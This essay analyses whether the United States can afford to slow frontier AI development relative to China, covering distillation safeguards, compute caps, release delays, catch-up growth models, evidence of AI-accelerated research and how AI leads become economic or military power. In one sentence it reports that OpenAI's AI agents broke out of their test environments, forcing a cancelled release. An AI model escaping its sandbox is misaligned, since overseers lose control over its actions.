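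American companies have since tried to stop the distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways round the safeguards. OpenAI says testers it asked to recover the hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure access to data rather than the effect on rivals' progress. They are also less informative about coding, where customers have to see what the model produces and where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have drafted most.

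The safeguards seem to be having an effect in China. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of the safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The safeguards also cost the American companies money, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

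### A cut in research compute

A country can slow its leading AI companies by capping the compute they use for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5 to one compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab's at the same level of capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because only some research can be done in parallel. If speed is proportional to some power of compute, then on these estimates it rises roughly with the square root (3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9). Halving a lab's research compute would then leave it with about 70 percent of its speed, and cutting it to a quarter would leave about half.

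By this formula, an American lab could give up about 70 percent of its compute before its research slowed to a Chinese lab's speed. Parrack suggests setting American research compute at about twice China's, which would still let the American lead grow, and using the rest for safety and security.

That last step is doubtful. American labs already have the advantage Parrack describes, and the Chinese labs' lag has not grown much. Epoch AI suspects that the capability gap has held steady because the compute gap has. If a lab that does research 1.9 times as fast is not pulling away, one that does it 1.4 times as fast (the formula's result for twice the compute) is unlikely to. Something is making up the difference for the Chinese labs, most likely drafting. For Parrack's plan to work, the United States would have to reduce the drafting too. Parrack does say that pacing would buy time to protect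 American labs from espionage, and that the lead is close to an illusion while China can steal models or copy methods.

How much a leader loses by slowing down depends on how much of the follower's pace comes from drafting. Suppose American labs start seven months ahead and halve their research compute for a year, which slows them to 70 percent of their old speed. They would make 8.4 months of progress in that year. If Chinese labs kept up the old American pace, the lead would shrink by 3.6 months, and it would disappear in just under two years if the cut continued. If half of the Chinese pace came from drafting and that half slowed in step with the leader, Chinese labs would run at 85 percent of the old pace. The lead would then shrink by 1.8 months a year and last almost four years. The 50 percent figure is an illustrative assumption. The estimates above support something of that order,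 but nobody has measured how the follower's speed responds when the leader slows.

The relation behind the IFP estimate converts a compute ratio into a fixed number of months, so halving American compute shortens the lead once, by about 3.25 months. Under the square-root formula, the loss recurs every year. The two approaches nearly agree after one year but are about four months apart after two. The IFP relation fits better if capability depends mainly on the size of the training run, and the square-root formula fits better if it depends mainly on the pace of research. The effect also depends on the type of cap. A cap set at a fixed share of each company's compute keeps the ratio between the countries stable, while a cap at a fixed amount becomes more restrictive every year because companies keep buying chips.

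Most safety rules take far less than half of a company's compute. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated 1 to 2 percent. He started with the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities, which he put at about $25 million a company. He expected the next generation of training runs to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits. At 2 percent, a tenfold advantage in training compute would become a 9.8-fold one, which by IFP's conversion shortens the lead by about three days.

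Alexander compared this with exporting chips to China, which on IFP's projections could cut the American advantage in new compute from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. By the same conversion, a drop from 10 to two would shorten the American lead by about seven and a half months. Alexander complained that some of the people who warn loudest about safety rules support the exports. His argument covers rules on testing and disclosure, but not pacing, which is meant to slow research down.

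### A delay in release

A government could instead let companies keep building models but require a longer wait before selling them. It is then important to distinguish the true gap, which is the lag between the best models each side has, released or not, from the public gap, which is the lag between the best models customers can use.

Suppose an American lab finishes and releases a model in January, and a Chinese lab matches it in August. The true gap, counted from when the model was finished, and the public gap, counted from its release, are both seven months. If the American lab has to hold the model until July instead, and the Chinese lab was not relying on it, the Chinese lab still matches it in August. The true gap remains seven months, but the public gap falls to one, and the American lab has only one month to sell the model before a Chinese equivalent exists.

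If the Chinese lab has to learn from the American model, it can only start in July, and it reaches the same level the following February. The public gap is back to seven months and the true gap has grown to 13, about what IFP thinks the gap would be without distillation. The real outcome would probably fall between these cases, since the Chinese lab could still learn from older models. The true gap doesn't shrink in either case, as long as the American lab keeps doing research at full speed while it waits. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that if distillation and the rest of drafting are worth about six months, a six-month delay takes away about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

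Holding a model back delays sales, which leaves less money for research, though ChinaTalk expects that much of the lost revenue would not go to Chinese labs. Theft is a larger worry. Holding a model back keeps customers from distilling it, but spies could still copy the model itself, and IFP says that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from doing so.

A delay also stops protecting people once someone else releases an equivalent model. IFP expected that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose release was restricted because of its hacking skills. That left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. A year-long delay would lose sales in its last eight months without keeping the capability out of circulation.

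### Where the estimates could fail

All of this depends on American companies keeping far more compute than Chinese ones. IFP says the United States already produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but its companies have only about ten times as much to use. It attributes this difference to approved sales, smuggling, weak rules on foreign chip factories and rented chips in overseas data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute good enough to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk also doubts that the department will enforce the rule.

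Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses those centres entirely, The Business Times reports. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the compute limits would mostly hurt the large initial training runs behind flagship models, and that blocking distillation would sooner affect the smaller updates between them.

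A long American slowdown could delay the decisive advances in AI until the 2030s, when China may be making significant numbers of its own advanced chips. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, expects China to reach that point in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and perhaps only in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. The essay, from a forecasting group that supports an agreement to stop racing, concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. A long slowdown would therefore have to come with strict export controls, or it would use up an American lead that was about to shrink anyway.

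China could also put its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, but that American chips were spread across many companies. If China put two thirds of its share into a single project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company might have 15 to 20 percent. With 1.5 to two times the compute, the American company would do research only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast by the square-root formula, and halving its compute would erase that advantage. Starting from the 3.5 to one ratio that Parrack uses, the same cut would leave the American company about a third faster. How well China concentrates its chips may therefore matter more to a pacing policy than the national totals that officials usually quote. A single project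 would, however, take chips that Chinese companies need to compete with each other and serve their customers.

A breakthrough in method could matter more than any of these ratios. Epoch AI expects richer labs to find more such improvements, because testing ideas takes compute and because these labs can pay researchers more. It estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. The big innovations behind today's models, including the Transformer design used in nearly all language models, came from Google and OpenAI. Still, labs with little compute have strong reasons to be efficient, and DeepSeek's designs have spread widely. Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough from a poorer lab. If one came during an American slowdown, American labs would have less compute for copying it.

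Drafting gives the objection only limited support, because it can carry a follower close to the leader but not past it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass anyone. But this also limits how much American advocates of pacing can rely on drafting. A leader that slows down also slows the follower, but only while it is still ahead. Once a Chinese lab drew level, it would have to rely on its own research, and if it could do that well, further American restraint would no longer slow it down.

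Blocking distillation makes this trade-off sharper. It should widen the American lead, since Chinese labs would have to make more of their progress themselves. But their pace would also depend less on the American one, so they would slow less when American labs slowed. An advocate of pacing who counts on a 13-month lead with distillation blocked cannot also count on distillation to slow China in step with the United States. ChinaTalk's reassuring cases avoid this inconsistency by assuming both the smaller lead and a dependent rival. Blocking access might also push Chinese companies to build the research capacity that Zhang wanted anyway.

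### How much of the lead a slowdown uses

Anthropic gave a small real example of slowing down on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. Amodei called the delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

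Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of that size. The delay probably hurts the country less than it hurts Anthropic, because the American lead depends on whichever company is in front, and OpenAI and Google did not have to stop. If the delay lasted longer, or all the leading companies joined in, the whole country would lose the time. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin it. But a single day's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei also published proposals for legislation that day.

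In the same essay, Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", and the lead would run out much faster in a stop than in a slowdown. If American research halted completely and Chinese labs kept their pace, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If American research instead continued at 70 percent of full speed, that lead would last just under two years, and a 13-month lead would last about three and a half. Drafting would lengthen each of these periods, but not indefinitely. These estimates also assume that both sides progress at a steady rate, which may be wrong if AI speeds up its own development.

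Parrack adds that the sprint these figures use as a baseline may be slower than it looks. During 2026 OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its AI agents broke out of their test environments. If a steadier pace avoided such accidents, pacing would set a company back less than the figures suggest. It is hard to know how much less, because the companies do not publish how far these interruptions set them back.

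David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite lesson from similar figures. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. People who think the first country to reach some threshold wins everything will see any loss of lead this way, while people who think a few months make little difference will be willing to give up some of that lead for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer.

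## When a lead grows and when it closes

A lead of six to nine months, the figure Sacks gave, could widen, hold steady or shrink even if nobody slowed down on purpose. Step 3 of the argument says that the gap lasts or grows, but whether it does depends on how today's progress affects tomorrow's, which the size of the lead alone doesn't show. Both sides may improve at a steady rate. A follower may improve faster the further it falls behind, because it has more to copy. Or AI may speed up AI research, so that whoever is ahead also moves faster. A leader considering a pause would draw a different conclusion from each possibility.

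### Steady growth

Steady growth is the case described earlier, in which the leader's capability, A, doubles every D months and the follower's, F, trails it by L months:

A/F = 2^(L/D)

The leader's capability divided by the follower's is 2^(lag / doubling time), so the ratio stays fixed as long as the lag and the doubling time do. If capability doubles every six months, a seven-month lag gives a ratio of 2^(7/6), or about 2.2. If it doubles every two months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2^(7/2), or about 11.

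METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human would take. According to the post *METR time horizons*, that length first seemed to double every seven months, but it doubled about every 3.5 months among more recent models. A follower seven months behind could therefore do tasks half as long as the leader's on the old trend, and a quarter as long on the new one. One caveat in the post is that METR's tasks are all coding tasks, which AI companies work on especially hard.

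Under steady growth, a one-month pause shortens the leader's lead by one month no matter when it happens, and that loss does not grow over time. If capability doubles every six months, the pause leaves the leader 11 percent less capable than it would have been, or 29 percent less if the doubling time is two months.

The gap between two countries' AI models can widen on a chart while the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the follower's best model can finish a two-hour task and the leader's can finish one that takes four and a half hours. A year later, after both figures have doubled twice, they are eight hours and 18. The difference has grown from two and a half hours to ten, but the ratio has not changed and the follower is still seven months behind.

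### Catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner than others, and wrote down two small models of how technology spreads. In the simpler one, people use whatever technology was available w years earlier, and w is shorter where they are better educated. This is steady growth with a fixed lag. The two economists thought it unrealistic, because the lag stayed the same however profitable the unused techniques were. In their other model the size of the gap matters:

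(dF/dt)/F = φ(H) × (T − F)/F

T is the best technology available, which grows at a constant rate λ. F is the technology that people actually use, H is their human capital, and φ(H) is the speed at which they put new techniques to work. In words, the follower's growth rate is proportional to how far behind it is. A follower that is far behind grows faster than the frontier, and its growth slows as it closes in, until it only matches the frontier's. From then on the gap stays at

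(T − F)/F = λ/φ(H)

The gap is wider where the frontier moves faster and narrower where people are better educated.

Suppose a leader's capability doubles every six months, growing about 11.6 percent a month, and has settled at 2.2 times the follower's. The follower's catch-up speed φ must then be about 0.093 a month. If the leader slows to 70 percent of its pace, the ratio falls to about 1.9 and stays there, with half of the drop coming within four months. The lead shrinks much less than in the earlier estimate, in which Chinese labs kept up the old American pace and erased it in just under two years. The estimates differ because a follower in Nelson and Phelps' model only adopts what others have discovered, so it can never draw level.

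Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, gave the follower research of its own. They applied the idea to whole countries, with the leading country's productivity, A, as the frontier:

(dF/dt)/F = g(H) + c(H) × (A/F − 1)

Here g(H) is the growth from a country's own innovation and c(H) is its catch-up rate. If the leader grows at a rate G, the follower settles at c/(c − g + G) of the leader's level, provided G is larger than g. If the leader slowed until G fell below g, the follower would eventually overtake it, which is what opponents of a unilateral limit expect.

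In this equation the term in brackets grows without limit as a country falls behind, so something always pulls it back. Benhabib and Spiegel's variant puts a ceiling on that pull:

(dF/dt)/F = g(H) + c(H) × (1 − F/A)

The bracket can now never exceed 1, so copying adds at most c(H) to growth, however much there is to copy. The economists' reasoning is that a very distant technology may be hard to adopt, for instance because it suits a country with different machines and skills. A follower falls behind for good if

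c(H) + g(H) − G < 0

that is, if the leader grows faster than the follower's own research and its fastest possible copying put together.

Suppose the leader grows 10 percent a year and the follower's own research gives it 4 percent. With a catch-up rate of 8 percent, the follower settles at a quarter of the leader's level. With a catch-up rate of 5 percent, it can grow at most 9 percent a year, so its level relative to the leader's falls by about 1 percent a year indefinitely. Without the ceiling on catch-up growth, the same follower would settle at about 45 percent of the leader's level.

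Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fitted the version with the ceiling better. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that line, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They say this is not a formal test, and a good match was to be expected because they estimated the line from the same years of data. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Such a gap can last for centuries. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*.

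China has many engineers and a record of copying American methods within months, so it is nowhere near that line, and neither is any country that could seriously consider slowing a frontier AI industry. For such a country, the effect of a limit depends on which term it changes. A development limit lowers g, the country's own research. A use limit could lower c if people who seldom work with AI become slow to adopt what comes next. A limit that kept people learning would raise H, and therefore both g and c. Nelson and Phelps also found that education has a higher return the faster technology is advancing, which is a reason to protect it now, at least where it helps people judge and adopt new methods.

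### When AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement would make a country's speed depend on its position. In a simple model, capability grows at a rate proportional to its own level, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. For a leader that starts at 1 and a follower 0.1 units of time behind, the equations are

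A(t) = 1/(1 − t)

F(t) = 1/(1.1 − t)

A/F = 1 + 0.1/(1 − t)

| Time t | Leader | Follower | Capability ratio | Ratio if the leader then pauses for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 6 |

The time lag is 0.1 in every row, or six months if one unit is five years, but the ratio grows from barely noticeable to overwhelming.

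How much a pause shrinks the lead therefore depends on when it happens. The pause in the last column lasts three months on the same scale. It reduces the ratio from 1.1 to 1.05 at the start, and from 11 to 6 near the end. Misjudging the length matters even more. If the leader pauses for 0.12, slightly longer than its lead, the follower ends up 2 percent ahead after a pause at the start and 25 percent ahead after a pause at 0.9. If the pause begins at 0.99, the follower's capability becomes infinite before the leader resumes.

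An early pause still shrinks the later lead, because it shifts the leader's whole curve to the right. A leader that paused for 0.05 at the start would be only a third more capable than the follower at 0.9, instead of twice as capable. But pausing early leaves time before the steep part of the curve to win back the lost months, perhaps by blocking distillation, or to persuade the follower to pause too. If what matters is who first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to break into any network, only the follower's lag counts, and a one-month pause shortens it by a month whenever the leader takes it.

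No real quantity reaches infinity, so suppose capability has a hard limit of 100. The leader reaches it at t = 0.99, when it is eleven times as capable as the follower. The follower catches up at t = 1.09. Feedback here produces a large lead that lasts about as long as the original lag, and the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that time to do something the follower cannot undo.

Feedback can also be weaker than this. A more general form is dA/dt = A^(1 + p), where p measures how strongly capability raises its own growth rate. Setting p = 1 gives the table above, and p = 0 gives steady growth. If p is negative, improvements get harder to find faster than better AI can make up for, and the ratio shrinks while the lag stays the same. With p = −0.5 and a lag of 0.1, the ratio falls from 1.11 at the start to 1.02 at t = 10. Economic history gives some reason for caution about assuming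 strong feedback. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a theory in which growth in the richest economies stopped accelerating because diminishing returns to research offset the growing number of researchers.

A government or a company could also interrupt the loop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones, and asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait adds little to a cycle that takes a year. If cycles shrank to weeks, the wait would take up most of the time, and a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year. This kind of limit therefore has almost no effect under steady growth and the most effect when feedback is strongest. For the same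 reason, it would put whoever adopted it alone at a greater disadvantage than any other kind of limit would.

### What the evidence of 2026 fits

If feedback is at work, progress should be speeding up, and AI should be the cause. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published a good deal of evidence on both points, most of it about themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the rise may not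 come from better agents.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Losing 30 percent of compute slows research to about 84 percent of its speed by the square-root formula from Parrack's estimates, so the agents would be worth a speed-up of roughly 1.2 times. This is a crude conversion of a survey answer, but the difference in measured progress is of a similar size. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report. That is 17 percent faster, although the periods differ. Over a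 shorter time, the agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so a huge increase in AI labour has so far come with a modest increase in speed.

People still came up with most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in safety and the later stages of training credited people with every core idea behind the company's two latest models, though some who work on pretraining said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that progress in pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, which the company attributed mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and partly to automation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he also thought an avalanche of fundamental advances could come "as soon as 2027".

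The strongest evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks spent with the company's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a capability index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards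 Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one model in the series came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he put the speed-up at about 1.4 times. Anthropic's gain also looks smaller against its rivals' models than against its own past, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even so, on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold of AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points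 out that the company based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October that its progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The News International reported that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Conditions may have changed in those few weeks, but more likely the two statements were based on different standards. If AI replaces work that people would have done in the same time, it can contribute a great deal to each new model without making the next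 one arrive sooner.

Tests of research ability outside the companies have also given mixed results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts choose experiments for eight open-ended problems. The model needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempt on each, and that efficiency had been doubling about every three months. Epoch AI gave models the harder task of inventing a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Choosing good experiments helps when compute is scarce, but strong feedback would also require AI to find new ideas.

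Forecasters disagree about the shape of AI capability curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared a straight line, a hyperbola (the shape of 1/(1 − t)) and other curves on four measures of capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique of that kind can raise the speed of progress once without raising it again. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with OpenAI's records of real work and finds that the length of task the company's agents could do reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

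The evidence so far fits steady growth at a new, faster rate better than it fits runaway growth. Feedback has begun, at least at Anthropic, but one doubling of the pace isn't enough to tell whether another will follow. If the pace rose no further, a field that used to double its capability every six months would now do so every three, and a seven-month lag would mean a capability ratio of about 5 instead of 2.2. If the pace kept doubling, every later estimate of how far a pause sets a country back would be out of date within months. The stable lag between American and Chinese models doesn't rule out continued doubling, because the lag stays constant in the feedback model too.

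### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The most ambitious version of the compounding argument is about whole economies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising nations pulled ahead of other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. It describes its conclusions as tentative.

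Countries' economies grow roughly exponentially today, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. After artificial general intelligence, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and growth could speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought writes this as Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the starting output and k sets the speed. This is the same curve as in the table, where the follower, 0.1 behind, is equivalent to a country that starts out 9 percent smaller. On these assumptions, the country that starts biggest ends up with almost all the output.

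Trade weakens this, because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other three quarters traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

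Chips are a harder obstacle, since no country makes advanced ones alone. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to replace equipment that foreign firms have spent decades perfecting, such as the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML. Forethought considers a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader's share would stay the same, so a leader that already had more than half would still win if its voters accepted the loss. A gradual separation would do less damage.

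Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The leader would have to stop other countries from learning its technology, which means blocking its own companies' most profitable exports and keeping others from taking apart its robots and chips. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by telling German workers, for example, how to build new machines, which would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this is most likely to happen through a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's chip controls.

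A LessWrong commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would get much harder once AIs do the research. No human employee would know the secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or hire away, and the leader's AI would be better at stopping hackers. Some of this secrecy already exists. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But rivals can still learn from the outputs of any model a company sells access to, and a company that doesn't sell access gives up the income that was supposed to make its country rich.

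The argument also depends on the feedback continuing, and bottlenecks could stop it. Anthropic's employees told METR that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a figure METR treated as very weak evidence. If that figure held for the work they do with AI, and the company as a whole moved twice as fast, then AI would have sped up about 55 percent of the work and left the rest at its old speed. Even infinitely fast AI could then make the company only about 2.2 times as fast as it was before AI, until AI also took over some of the remaining work. OpenAI names two such bottlenecks, tasks that are hard to automate and the compute for experiments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several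 times during the review and had little confidence in the finding.

Outside the laboratory, growth depends on things that people or robots have to build. More compute requires chip factories and power stations, which take years to plan and build. By Forethought's figures, the world's productive capital (its machines, buildings and equipment) is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival matched its AI would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. Forethought first estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after artificial general intelligence, and has since said that faster doubling looks more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years, and its rivals would have equally good AI after the first nine months.

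## From a lead in AI to wealth and military power

A lead in AI might fail to make a country rich for reasons other than slow-growing factories and power stations. Step 4 of the argument is that a gap in AI turns into lost income, security or influence. For that to happen, someone has to run the better model on enough chips, and firms or armed forces have to adopt it. They usually also have to reorganise their work before it brings them more output or victories. A country can build the best models and still fail at any of these points.

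### Chips, users and reorganised work

Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, begins with the chips. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, and argued that the United States would keep the more important advantage anyway. Training one good model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, much as a small factory can still turn out one excellent product. Serving that model to a whole economy takes far more. Heim pictures AI systems as remote employees, so the number a country can put to work is

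AI workers = compute for running models / compute per AI worker

He estimated that the United States had about ten times China's compute and could therefore employ about ten times as many AI workers, even if both countries had the same model. The figures in his chart, 77 percent of compute capacity for the United States and 12 percent for China, give a ratio closer to six. Chinese models did not catch up that year, but his argument does not depend on that.

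A country short of chips can compensate by cutting the compute each AI worker needs. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026) describes how Chinese companies do this, for instance with models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. If Chinese companies cut compute per worker by twice the factor that American companies did, the American advantage in AI workers would halve. American companies use similar methods but need them less.

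Chips also provide no computing power until someone installs them and supplies electricity. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick, by the end of 2025. Only about 12 to 16 million were probably running, because installation takes three to six months. In the United States, AI companies warn of electricity shortages, which could lengthen that delay. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan.

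The United States has most of the chips but ranks 21st in the world for the share of working-age people who use AI, at 31.3 percent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranks first, at 70.1 percent. Microsoft's earlier *Global AI adoption in 2025* had already concluded that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the figures come from anonymised data on Microsoft's own platforms, scaled up to whole populations, and are less certain for parts of China. A programmer who runs twenty AI agents all day also counts the same as someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe, so the ranking can't show whether the Emirates gain more from AI than the United States does.

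Even heavy use of AI may change little until firms reorganise. Electric motors reached American factories in the 1880s, but owners at first used them to turn the same central shafts that steam engines had turned. Most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit the flow of work.

A country can gain more from using a weaker AI model widely than its rival gains from using a better one narrowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's model lets people do tasks 1.5 times as fast and its firms use it for 20 percent of their work. The follower's model lets people do tasks only 1.3 times as fast, but its firms use it for half of their work. Output per hour then rises by about 7 percent in the leading country and 13 percent in the other. To match that without wider use, the leader's model would have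 to let people do tasks about 2.4 times as fast. The calculation assumes that quality and breadth of use are independent. In practice a better model is useful for more tasks, so a lead in quality will also bring some lead in breadth of use.

Armies also have to reorganise to make good use of new technology. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916. In 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than the French and British had, partly because it massed them in armoured divisions and gave their crews radios, while the French spread many of theirs among the infantry.

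Hacking is the main exception. A small team can use a new model against a rival's networks within days, with no factories to build and no workforce to retrain. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay on countries without frontier AI, Leicht lists hacking and financial trading among the contests where how good a model needs to be depends on the opponent's AI. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in hacking. Leicht cites early media reports that the US National Security Agency might already be using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations while adversaries had no access to it.

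### The claim of a decisive advantage

In Situational Awareness, a widely read essay series from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He compares this advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth.

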